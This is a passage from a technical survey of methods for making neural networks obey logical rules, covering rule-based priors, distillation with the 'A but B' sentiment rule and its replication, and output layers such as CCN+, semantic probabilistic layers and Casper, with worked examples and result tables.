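Here w is a set of weights, and g is larger for outputs that fit the rule. Because the constraint depends only on the model, constraining the posterior is equivalent to changing the prior.

For a yes-or-no decision, g can be twice the probability that the network gives to the required answer. A network that gives the required answer a probability of 0.9 then gets a factor of 1.8 at each sampled input, and one that gives it 0.1 gets 0.2. After five inputs, the prior favours the first network by 9⁵, or about 59,000, to one. Training data can still outweigh this preference, so the rule is a soft constraint.

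Yang and colleagues tested the method on intensive care records, with 405,000 training cases and 69,000 test cases. The network had to predict whether doctors should treat a patient for low blood pressure. Two rules required treatment, one for patients with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, and the other for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate. Yang and colleagues measured violations at 5,000 points sampled from the regions the rules cover.

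| Network | Test accuracy | Test F1 score | Share of sampled points that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 73.8% | 0.222 | 78.3% |
| Prior with rules | 70.6% | 0.290 | 13.6% |

The rules cut violations by more than 80%. Accuracy fell by about three points while the F1 score rose, though Yang and colleagues describe the two networks as equally accurate. They had chosen rules for regions with little training data, where the network could not easily learn the same information from examples. The sampled points are not real patients, so the violation figures do not measure how often the network would break a rule in a hospital.

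In a second test, the rule contradicted the training labels. These came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found COMPAS to be biased against African American defendants. The rule tied each prediction to whether the person had actually reoffended within two years. An ordinary network labelled 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of others as high-risk. With the rule, it labelled 33.5% and 30.6%. Accuracy at reproducing the COMPAS labels fell from 83.7% to 70.8%, as Yang and colleagues expected, since the rule was meant to override those labels. Because the dataset was small, they measured all of this on the training data, so the results do not show how well the correction works for new defendants.

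The choice of prior also affects the amount of computation, because each sampled input adds a factor to calculate. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a version that learns a suitable prior once and reuses it for several datasets. A later paper, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, presents a method that also learns a prior, one that favours weights consistent with what experts know. It reports that the method performs better than ordinary Bayesian neural networks and comparably to non-Bayesian methods.

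None of these priors makes a rule a hard constraint. A developer can enforce the rule at the inputs tested by drawing networks from the posterior and discarding any that break it there. Yang and colleagues tried this on a small artificial problem with 100 sampled networks. They discarded all 100 under the ordinary prior, but only 4% under a prior built from five sampled inputs.

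## Training a network to imitate its rule-corrected predictions

Hu and colleagues adapt posterior regularization to neural networks. They correct a network's predictions with the rules, then train the network to match both the corrected predictions and the true labels. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output probabilities. Here the student is the network and the teacher is the same network, with the same weights, after its predictions are corrected. If the training works, the network follows the rules without correction at prediction time.

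### Building the teacher

The teacher is the projection from posterior regularization, with the price of breaking a rule fixed in advance:

q(y) = p(y) × exp( −C × Σ w × (1 − r(y)) ) / Z

Here p(y) is the network's probability for output y, r(y) is the truth value of a rule if the output is y, and w is the confidence in that rule. The sum runs over the rules. The constant C sets the overall strength of the correction, and Hu and colleagues use C = 6. For the shark photograph, a rule with w = 1 multiplies the forbidden output's probability by e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025. After renormalization, that probability falls from 0.42 to about 0.002.

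Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples and compute the network's probabilities p.
2. Compute the teacher's probabilities q from p and the rules.
3. Adjust the weights to lower (1 − π) × (loss on the true labels) + π × (loss on the teacher's probabilities).

The imitation strength π starts at 0, because an untrained network makes poor predictions and its teacher is built from them. It then rises as 1 − 0.95ᵗ, where t is the number of passes through the training data. The teacher has 5% of the weight after one pass, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

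Standard posterior regularization would apply the rules only to unlabelled examples. Hu and colleagues found it crucial to apply both losses to the same labelled examples, so that the network has to balance the two. In a sentiment task where they kept the labels of only 5% of the training sentences and used the rest as unlabelled text, their teacher reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the standard method.

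### The "A but B" rule

The sentiment task was to classify sentences from reviews as positive or negative. The rule requires a sentence of the form "A but B" to have the same sentiment as clause B, as in "the plot is thin and the jokes fall flat, but the acting is wonderful". To apply the rule, the method runs the network a second time, on clause B alone.

Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.3 probability of being positive and clause B a probability of 0.9. The rule consists of two implications, and Hu and colleagues average their truth values:

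- If the label is positive, "sentence positive implies B positive" has the value 0.9 and the reverse implication has the value 1. The average is 0.95.
- If the label is negative, the first implication has the value 1, because its condition is false, and the reverse has the value 0.1. The average is 0.55.

| Label | Network | Truth of the rule | Factor exp(−6 × (1 − r)) | Product | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
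| Positive | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 0.222 | 0.83 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.17 |

The teacher changes the prediction from negative to positive. If the true label is positive and π is 0.5, the network trains towards a probability of about 0.91, halfway between 1 and 0.83.

Even if the network is certain that clause B is positive, the rule multiplies the odds of a positive sentence by at most e³ ≈ 20. If the network gives the whole sentence less than about a 0.05 probability of being positive, the teacher therefore also predicts negative. Hu and colleagues mention a sharper version of the rule, which would have truth values of 0.9 and 0.1 in this example and raise the teacher's probability to 0.98.

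The teacher can also be wrong, because the same network classifies clause B. If the network misclassifies "the acting is wonderful" as negative, the rule pushes the prediction for the whole sentence toward negative.

For a sentence without "but", the rule holds for any label, so the teacher's prediction equals the network's own. Imitating the teacher then adds nothing to training, and the method only multiplies the influence of the true label by 1 − π. About 85% of the sentences in the three datasets that Hu and colleagues used do not contain "but".

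### The first results

Hu and colleagues tested the rule on SST2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, and on two other sets of reviews. Their base model was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. After training, they predicted with either the student or the teacher, which applies the rule again. The table gives the percentage of sentences classified correctly.

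| Dataset | Network without the rule | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| MR film reviews | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| CR product reviews | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

The SST2 experiments also included simpler ways to use the rule. Giving the network only the clause after "but" raised accuracy by just 0.1 points, to 87.3%. Projecting the predictions of an ordinary trained network gave 87.9%. Training the projected network without a separate imitation step gave 88.3%, but its underlying network reached only 85.1% and so judged the clause after "but" less reliably. Based on these figures, distillation appears to have contributed more than projection, and the student appears to have learned the rule.

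The second task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A hard rule excluded impossible sequences of tags, such as a tag for the inside of an organisation's name directly after one for the beginning of a person's name. A soft rule encouraged the network to give the same type to items in the same position in a list. For instance, if "Juventus" is an organisation in a numbered list, "Barcelona" on the next line probably is too. Hu and colleagues considered the list rule noisy, so they capped π at 0.9.

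Without rules, the network had an F1 score of 89.55. With both rules, the teacher reached 91.18 but the student only 89.93. Almost all of the teacher's gain came from the tag-sequence rule, which alone raised its score to 91.11. Only 1.7% of the names appeared in lists.

The student gained less because it largely chooses each tag separately, while the rules concern combinations of tags. For the shark photograph, the teacher under the hard rule gives shark a total probability of 0.483 and fish 0.690, and never predicts a shark that is not a fish. A student that treats the labels as independent can match both totals exactly and still give "shark but not fish" a probability of 0.483 × 0.310 ≈ 0.15. Building a new teacher from this student and training the student to match it would lower that probability to about 0.07. It would also lower P(shark) to 0.39, because the student, unlike the teacher,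 can only adjust the probability of each label and not the dependence between them.

### A second look with 100 random seeds

A network starts training from random weights, so two runs of the same method can give different results. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) measured this variation in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* by training the base network 100 times on whole SST2 sentences. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%. This 3.7-point range is wider than the 2.1-point gain Hu and colleagues had reported for the teacher.

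They then repeated the original experiment with the published code and the same settings, and averaged the results over 100 runs. As in the original, the networks trained on labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. They used the sharper form of the rule. The last column covers only the "A but B" sentences, about 210 of the 1,821 in the test set.

| Training | Projection at prediction time | Original accuracy | Average of 100 runs | Average on "but" sentences |
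|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Ordinary | yes | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Distillation | no | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Distillation | yes | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

The averages reverse the original conclusion. Projecting an ordinary network's predictions raised accuracy on "but" sentences by 9.3 points, while distillation alone raised it by 1.9. With both, accuracy was 0.4 points lower than with projection alone. Projection corrected about 20 more test sentences than it made wrong, which accounts for its whole gain of 1.07 points on the full test set.

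Krishna and colleagues also measured how far each network was from following the rule. They computed KL(q‖p), the divergence between the projected and original predictions, and averaged it over the "but" sentences and the 100 runs. The average was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the distilled one. If distillation had taught the rule, projection would have changed the distilled network's predictions much less.

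The weights may have captured so little of the rule for two reasons. The rule applied to only 11.1% of the training sentences and 3.5% of the phrases, and the network was poorly suited to learning it. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used the same design, describes filters that cover three, four or five words at a time. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the sentence. Once a clause is longer than a few words, the network has no direct way to detect whether a phrase came before or after "but". Projection avoids this problem because it separates the clauses first.

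**Learning the pattern without the rule.** Krishna and colleagues next replaced the network's word vectors with vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence, and did not give this network the rule. All the networks in these tests trained only on whole sentences, so the figures are lower than in the table above.

On "but" sentences, the ordinary network averaged 78.69% without projection and 83.40% with it. The network with ELMo reached 86.51% without any rule. Projection raised this to 87.20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ELMo network's KL divergence from the rule was 0.13, half that of the other two networks. ELMo had learned from a large amount of ordinary text, which brought the network closer to the rule than direct training on the rule did.

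Some sentences in SST2 are ambiguous, so their labels are doubtful, which affects any measurement of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each of 447 test sentences that contained "but" or a negation. One sentence praises two actors and then complains that the story sabotages their screen time. SST2 labels it positive, but only one of the nine raters agreed, while five called it negative and three neutral. The rule's prediction would be scored as wrong, even though it matches the rating most of them gave.

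Projection helped less when Krishna and colleagues left out the more ambiguous sentences. It lowered average accuracy on the clearest ones, those with average ratings above about 0.85 or below about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). This may be because networks already classify clear sentences well, so misreading clause B is more likely to make a correct prediction wrong than to correct a wrong one.

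### Enforcing a rule or teaching it

For this rule, the benefit came almost entirely from applying it at prediction time, which is possible even with a black-box model. A user can send the model the whole sentence, then clause B alone, and combine the two answers with the teacher formula. This requires one extra query for each sentence with "but".

A network that has been taught a rule doesn't have to check the rule when it makes predictions, but the developer has to test how much of the rule the network learned. Hu and colleagues point out that teaching is useful when checking a rule takes a lot of computation, or when the rule depends on information available only during training.

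Projection also helps less when the model classifies clause B poorly. It added 9.3 points on "but" sentences when the training data included labelled phrases, and 4.7 when the data contained only whole sentences. A network trained on phrases is probably better at classifying a clause by itself.

Training a network on its rule-corrected predictions helps more when good labels are scarce, as in the word-alignment and citation experiments. SST2 has 6,920 labelled training sentences, so there is less for the "but" rule to add.

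Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit with unreliable labels. They trained on labels from paid online workers, who often disagreed, instead of labels from experts. Their method estimates each true label from the workers' answers, each worker's reliability and the network's own prediction. It then corrects these estimates with the rules and trains the network on a mixture of the corrected and uncorrected estimates. The table compares this method with AggNet, which uses the same underlying model without rules. The sentiment scores are accuracies averaged over 50 runs, and the name-finding scores are F1 scores averaged over 30 runs.

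| Task | AggNet, no rules | Student | Teacher | Network trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, "but" rule | 78.47 | 78.85 | 79.22 | 79.26 |
| Finding names, tag-sequence rules | 60.09 | 62.69 | 64.06 | 72.98 |

Here the student did improve, partly because the rules corrected the training labels, raising the F1 score of the estimated name tags from 75.04 to 79.14. In the name-finding task, the method also gave more weight to sentences that more workers had labelled, so the rules may not explain the whole gain. The teacher still did better than the student on both tasks, so applying the rules again at prediction time helped.

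### Learning the rules as well

A fixed "but" rule treats every "but" the same way, and someone has to choose the rule's weight. Hu, Yang and colleagues tried to remove both limitations in *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge* (2016). Their system learns to classify the relation between neighbouring clauses as consistent, contrastive (the second clause opposes the first and matters more) or concessive (the second opposes the first but matters less). This allows a "but" to introduce a minor reservation without reversing the sentiment of the sentence.

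The system also uses more than 3,000 rules about negated words, such as the rule that "good" shortly after "not" suggests a negative clause. It sets the rules' weights by maximising the probability that the teacher gives to the true labels, so a rule that often pushes the teacher towards wrong labels loses influence. During training, the network learns from the teacher, while the adjustable parts of the rules learn from both the teacher and the labels. The paper reports better accuracy than networks trained on both sentence and clause labels. But learned rules are harder to check than handwritten ones because they are partly encoded in other neural networks.

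### Tests on later language models

In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) compared 40 sentiment classifiers, half of them trained with distillation. Some used BERT, a larger language model than ELMo, to represent the words. The table shows the accuracy of the convolutional networks whose word representations stayed fixed during training, measured only on sentences to which a rule applies. These sentences contain "but" in SST2 and may instead contain "yet", "though" or "while" in the tweets.

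| Word representation | SST2, ordinary | SST2, distilled | Tweets, ordinary | Tweets, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 75.4 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| GloVe | 73.3 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| BERT | 82.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 76.5 |

Distillation changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points, and on SST2 it lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Switching from word2vec, which gives each word a fixed vector, to BERT added 7 to 9 points. A smaller study by the same researchers, *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (2022), had also found distillation ineffective.

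Gupta and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction. For every classifier, fewer than 25% of the test sentences were both correctly classified and clearly decided by the right clause. The test is strict because the difference between the clauses had to be statistically significant and many clauses contain only a few words, so the low figures do not show that the classifiers used the wrong clause in the remaining sentences.

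An alternative is to apply the rule to the network's input. Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023), in *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers*, trained a second network to find the clause the rule selects and hide the other words. On tweets with opposing clauses, this method scored higher than distillation on a combined measure of accuracy and reliance on the right clause. However, the test favoured this method because the researchers had discarded tweets whose overall sentiment did not match that clause.

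Later models may need the "but" rule less. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) tested a sentiment model on 410 sentences whose two clauses had opposite sentiments. The model classified 84.63% correctly from the whole sentence and 84.39% from the second clause alone, so including the opposing first clause barely changed its accuracy.

Teaching a language model rules can still help with logical patterns it has not picked up from text. *RuleBert* (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on soft rules. On a test of whether a model can tell a statement from its negation, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, the rule-trained model scored 86.3% after two passes through the training data, compared with 67.6% for the model without rule training. After a third pass, the two models scored about the same, at 82.5% and 82.7%.

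## Output layers that cannot break a rule

A network that has learned a rule during training can still break it. Developers can prevent this with a final layer whose arithmetic never produces a forbidden output, whatever the rest of the network computes. Most of these layers are differentiable, so they can train the network with the layer in place.

### Raising one label to match another

The simplest layer takes the larger of two probabilities. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, use it for hierarchies, where every rule has the form "shark implies fish":

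new P(fish) = max( P(fish), P(shark) )

In the running example, P(fish) rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and P(shark) stays at 0.7. Fish is now at least as probable as shark, so no threshold can return "shark" without "fish".

Conditioning on the rule, by contrast, changes both probabilities, to 0.690 for fish and 0.483 for shark. The two methods differ more when the network assigns fish a very low probability. If P(fish) were 0.01, conditioning would lower P(shark) to about 0.02, but taking the maximum would still give 0.7 for both labels.

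The layer also affects what the network learns. Suppose a photograph shows a trout, and the network gives P(shark) = 0.3 and P(fish) = 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both, and the ordinary log loss is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln 0.3. Its slope is −1.9 with respect to P(shark) and 0 with respect to P(fish), so training would increase P(shark) even though the photograph shows a trout.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz avoid this by changing the loss. When a photograph shows a fish, P(shark) counts towards the fish prediction only if the fish is a shark. For the trout, the fish part of the loss becomes −ln 0.1, and the slopes are 1.4 for P(shark) and −10 for P(fish), so training now lowers P(shark) and raises P(fish).

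Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz do not regard the layer as a simple add-on, because it is meant to be used with the loss. But taking a maximum requires only the two probabilities, so a user can also apply the layer to a trained black-box model.

Their coherent-by-construction network, CCN, extends the layer to rules with several conditions, such as "if a medical image shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower abdomen." Rules with "not" can allow more than one smallest correction. For example, either A alone or B alone satisfies both "A if not B" and "B if not A". CCN excludes rules that depend on each other through "not" in this way, so it can find the one smallest set of labels that includes the network's own labels and obeys the rules. This takes time proportional to the number of rules.

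### Rules that exclude labels

CCN can add labels but not remove them, so it cannot handle most of the rules in the driving dataset ROAD-R, where 214 of the 243 rules forbid two labels from occurring together. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, presents a version that can also lower a label's probability.

CCN+, as Buleshnyi and colleagues describe it, processes the labels in a fixed order. It first rewrites each rule so that the conclusion is about whichever of the rule's labels comes last. Suppose a model gives P(shark) = 0.7 and P(fish) = 0.4. If shark comes before fish, the rule is "shark implies fish", and the layer raises P(fish) to 0.7. If fish comes first, the same rule becomes "not a fish implies not a shark", and the layer lowers P(shark) to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the system returns both labels in the first case and neither in the second.

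Two rules can also set conflicting bounds on a later label's probability. Suppose a third label, "mammal", comes between shark and fish, with the rule "mammal implies not fish". If P(shark) is 0.7 and P(mammal) is 0.6, the shark rule requires P(fish) to be at least 0.7, while the mammal rule requires it to be at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

CCN+ prevents such conflicts by compiling the rules before it makes any predictions. Here it combines the two rules by cancelling "fish" against "not fish", which leaves "not a shark, or not a mammal". The layer applies this new rule first and lowers P(mammal) to 0.3, so P(fish) can be 0.7. Compiling can create many rules, since ten rules that require a label and ten that forbid it can combine into as many as 100 new ones.

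*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides such layers as a package for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one rule per line. The layer can be part of training, or it can correct the outputs of a finished model. The latter suits users with restricted access to the model. PiShield also accepts linear inequalities, such as a requirement that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading be at least as high as their lowest.

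Training with these layers raised the average score from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions, from 0.288 to 0.303 on ROAD-R, and from 0.430 to 0.458 for generating synthetic tables. These results do not show how much a user would gain by adding a layer to a model that is already trained.

In the ROAD-R work, Giunchiglia and colleagues tested training and correction separately. In training, they added a penalty based on soft logic. For correction, they used a solver that took about a millisecond per prediction. They compared changing as few labels as possible with favoring changes to labels on which the model was usually imprecise or had little confidence for that prediction.

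The table shows their results averaged over six video models. The score is a standard 0-to-100 measure of how well a model finds and labels objects in each frame.

| Method | Average score | Guarantees the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 29.57 | no |
| Correction, fewest changes | 29.30 | yes |
| Correction, weighted changes | 29.64 | yes |
| Penalty in training (Łukasiewicz logic) | 30.25 | no |
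| Penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | yes |

The correction that made the fewest changes lowered the scores of all six models, while the weighted correction lowered none. The penalty accounted for most of the gain in score but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. The differences are small, and Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best setting of each method, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

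### Building the rule into a distribution

A layer that adjusts each label's probability does not say how probable each combination of labels is. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that gives a probability to every combination y:

p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here q is a distribution that the network computes, c(y) is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q(y) × c(y) over all combinations. If q treats the labels as independent, this is ordinary conditioning, which gives "shark and fish" a probability of 0.483.

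The advantage of the layer is that q can also represent links between labels. For instance, q can be a mixture of two simpler distributions:

- With weight 0.4, the photograph certainly shows a shark and a fish.
- With weight 0.6, it shows a shark with probability 0.5 and certainly no fish.

This mixture also has P(shark) = 0.7 and P(fish) = 0.4, but it gives "shark and fish" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.28. Applying the rule raises that probability to 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.571 and leaves 0.429 for "neither". Two networks with the same probability for each label can therefore give different results once the rule is applied.

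To compute Z, the layer uses the same kind of circuit as the semantic loss. For the shark rule, the two alternatives are "not a shark", with or without a fish, and "shark and fish":

0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6) + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

Replacing each addition with a maximum finds the most probable permitted output. The result is the larger of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the answer is "shark and fish".

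Another version of the layer puts the learned probabilities inside the circuit. The network might give 0.517 to "not a shark" and 0.483 to "shark and fish", then divide the 0.517 between "fish" and "no fish". No branch leads to "shark but not fish", so the probabilities already add up to 1 and the layer doesn't need to rescale them.

A developer can add this layer to a network that is already trained, but the layer takes the network's internal features as input and has its own weights to train. It therefore does not suit a user who sees only the outputs, though that user can still condition the output probabilities on the rule.

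Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid-path and sushi-ranking tasks that Xu and colleagues had used to test the semantic loss. They also tested it on finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the video game *Warcraft II*, where each type of terrain has a weight.

| Task and method | All labels right | Individual labels right | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
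| Grid paths, ordinary network | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid paths, semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Grid paths, new layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Sushi, ordinary network | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi, semantic loss | 15.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Sushi, new layer | 20.8% | 72.4% | 100% |
| Warcraft, ordinary network | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| Warcraft, semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
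| Warcraft, new layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

On the Warcraft maps, the layer got the whole route right far more often than an ordinary network did, but it got slightly fewer individual squares right. When the layer misses the best route, it returns another complete route, which can be almost as good even if it differs in many squares. An ordinary network more often returns most of the right route with a gap in it.

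Ahmed and colleagues also compared the layer with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer for hierarchies on 12 datasets, with 56 to 4,130 labels each. Both always obeyed the hierarchy, but the new layer got the full set of labels right significantly more often on 11 of the 12. On a dataset of microscopic algae, the new layer got every label right for 58.7% of examples and the older one for 48.2%. On one of the gene datasets, they did so for 8.0% and 5.2%, so more than nine in ten predictions from either layer obeyed every rule but still contained a mistake.

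### Why the circuit can grow exponentially

A circuit's size depends on how much it has to track. Suppose two cameras film the same scene, and a rule requires them to agree on 20 yes-or-no labels. A circuit that goes through all of the first camera's labels before the second's needs a separate branch for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible label sets, because each set requires different labels from the second camera. Each extra label doubles the number of branches.

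An order that handles each label for both cameras together avoids this problem. The circuit then needs only 20 small pieces, each meaning "both yes or both no", and multiplies them.

Other rules have no known order that keeps the circuit small. One is the one-to-one rule for word alignment, because a small circuit would make it easy to count the possible matchings, and no easy way to do that is known. The rule for valid routes on a 12 × 12 map is also hard to encode in a small circuit, and Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit size of 10¹⁰ for it. The layer's running time is proportional to the size of the rule's circuit multiplied by the size of the circuit for q.

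### One branch for each alternative

Some rules concern numbers, such as a limit on the speed of a robot arm. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues) handles rules about both numbers and yes-or-no labels by writing a rule as a list of alternatives and giving the network one output branch for each alternative.

Their example is the rule that x must be at least 2 or at most −2. The branches use the function g(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive:

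- branch 1: g(x) + 2, which is always above 2
- branch 2: −g(−x) − 2, which is always below −2

If the network's raw output is 0.5, the branches return about 2.97 and −2.47. The network also learns a probability for each branch, and the output satisfies the rule whichever branch it selects. For "not a shark, or a fish", one branch would set shark to "no" and leave fish unconstrained, and the other would set fish to "yes" and leave shark unconstrained.

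The network has to train with these branches, because attaching them to a finished network would change outputs that were already correct. For example, a raw output of 3 obeys the rule, but branch 1 would turn it into about 5.05.

The number of branches can also grow quickly. Twenty rules of the form "A or B", each about different labels, produce 2²⁰ combinations of alternatives. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that the Warcraft task would need trillions of branches.

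### Larger problems

*Casper*, from November 2026, describes a layer for problems that are too large for these circuits. The layer goes through the output variables in an order the user chooses. If the values chosen so far allow a variable's most probable value, the layer leaves the variable's probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it selects the most probable allowed value and changes the probabilities just enough to rank that value first. It measures changes by squared distance instead of KL divergence.

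In the running example with shark first, the layer predicts "shark", at 0.7, and must then predict "fish". It raises P(fish) from 0.4 to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, where 0.01 is the margin between "yes" and "no". The table compares this result with those of the other layers.

| Layer | P(shark) | P(fish) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.400 | shark but not fish |
| CCN, or CCN+ with shark first | 0.700 | 0.700 | shark and fish |
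| CCN+ with fish first | 0.400 | 0.400 | neither |
| Semantic probabilistic layer, independent labels | 0.483 | 0.690 | shark and fish |
| Casper with shark first | 0.700 | 0.505 | shark and fish |
| Casper with fish first | 0.495 | 0.400 | neither |

In the semantic probabilistic layer's row, the output in the last column is the most probable combination of labels. In the other rows, it is every label with a probability above 0.5.

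Casper never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss the best permitted output, just as a beam search of width one can.

Like CCN+, Casper compiles the rules in advance so that no choice leads to a dead end. The time required depends on the conflict width, roughly the largest number of earlier variables the layer has to consider at once. With w such variables and up to k values for each, the time grows in proportion to k^(w+1). For yes-or-no variables, that factor is about 2,000 when w is 10 and about 2 trillion when w is 40. Casper is therefore fast only when the rules link each variable to a few others in the chosen variable order.

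The main test used Warcraft maps of two sizes and limited every method to five seconds per training example. The table gives the percentage of routes that had the lowest possible total weight and the percentage that were valid, meaning connected and ending at the goal.

| Method | 12 × 12, cheapest | 12 × 12, valid | 30 × 30, cheapest | 30 × 30, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
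| CCN+ | 74.2 | 100 | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Casper, training only | 57.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| Casper, prediction only | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Casper, both | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |

On the 30 × 30 maps, Casper was the only method that always returned a valid route. The approximate methods that finished in time returned one in less than 7% of cases. But only 12.1% of Casper's routes were correct, meaning optimal as well as valid.

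The time limit affects the comparison. Ahmed and colleagues had already run the semantic probabilistic layer on 12 × 12 maps, so it can do the task and failed here only because it was too slow. The test also left out methods that estimate how hard each square is to cross and pass the estimates to a route-finding program, which always returns a valid route.

Casper works almost as well when a user adds it after training. Training with the layer and then removing it gave results close to those of an ordinary network, so nearly all the benefit came from applying the rules at prediction time. Krishna and colleagues found the same for the "but" rule.

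Casper also handled sums of up to 1,024 handwritten digits, where the predicted total must equal the sum of the predicted digits. Obeying this rule does not help much if the network misreads a digit. A network that reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time would read all 1,024 correctly in only about 0.6% of cases.

The layer covers only hard rules about outputs with a fixed list of possible values. It does not handle soft rules or continuous quantities.

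### Testing layers on artificial rules

Real datasets come with a fixed set of rules, so they cannot show how a layer's performance changes as the rules become stricter. Buleshnyi and colleagues, in their November 2026 study, generated tasks with 15 yes-or-no labels and random rules, each joining three labels or their negations with "or". They compared an ordinary network with three alternatives:

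- CCN+ on top of the network
- a solver that changes the fewest labels needed to obey the rules
- a second network that predicts the labels one at a time, using the labels it has already chosen, but never sees the rules

The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary network. A prediction counts as correct only if all 15 labels are right.

| Number of rules | Ordinary network breaks a rule | CCN+ | Solver | One label at a time |
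|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 45 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 60 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

CCN+ changed accuracy only slightly here, by amounts close to the margin of error. The difference was somewhat clearer with 30 rules and 16,000 training examples, where CCN+ was 1.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that it does worse than the solver because it corrects labels one by one instead of looking for the nearest permitted combination.

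The way they made the true labels may also favour the solver. They trained a network to give varied outputs close to permitted ones, then changed the fewest labels needed to make each output obey the rules. The solver applies the same correction. On ROAD-R, where people labelled the videos, changing the fewest labels slightly lowered the score.

The network that predicts one label at a time was the most accurate in every row, without being given the rules. It broke them in 1.1% of predictions with 30 rules and in none with 60. It can learn which labels occur together, as the semantic probabilistic layer can, but it does not guarantee that its outputs obey the rules.

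### What the guarantee covers

The output of each of these layers provably obeys the written rules for every possible input. The proof does not depend on the training data, so it also holds for a photograph unlike any in that data.

A prediction that satisfies the rule can still be wrong, and the layer can even add mistakes. Suppose the rule is that every shark is a fish, and a network gives a photograph of a dolphin P(shark) = 0.9 and P(fish) = 0.1. If the layer enforces the rule by setting P(fish) to the maximum of the two, P(fish) rises to 0.9, and the system gets two labels wrong instead of one.

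The guarantee also covers only the rules as written, which may differ from what their author meant. Stoian and colleagues give an example file with four rules for traffic lights. Together, they require that exactly one of red, yellow and green is true if the image contains a traffic light. If the model predicts no traffic light, all four rules hold automatically, so the layer would accept "red and green, but no traffic light". Preventing this requires a further rule that any colour implies a traffic light. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that their 243 driving rules may be incomplete, and Hoernle and colleagues state that their method assumes the rules are correct.

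The rules must also be consistent with each other. Casper's compilation step reports an error if no output can satisfy them all, but it accepts a mistaken rule that forbids only some correct outputs.

These guarantees hold only if the user reads the output in a particular way. Casper guarantees only that the most probable value of each variable fits the rules. In the running example, it returns 0.7 for shark and 0.505 for fish, so a user who raised the threshold to 0.6 would get "shark but not fish" again. The semantic probabilistic layer gives every forbidden combination of labels zero probability, but thresholding each label separately can still produce one.

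Finally, the argument covers the method but not the code that implements it. PiShield's rule files refer to outputs by number, so if a developer reorders the outputs without updating the file, the layer will enforce the wrong rules without warning. Checking each final output against a separate copy of the rules, written with label names, would catch this mistake and most errors in the layer's code, but not a rule that is wrong in both copies.

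## Applying rules to language models

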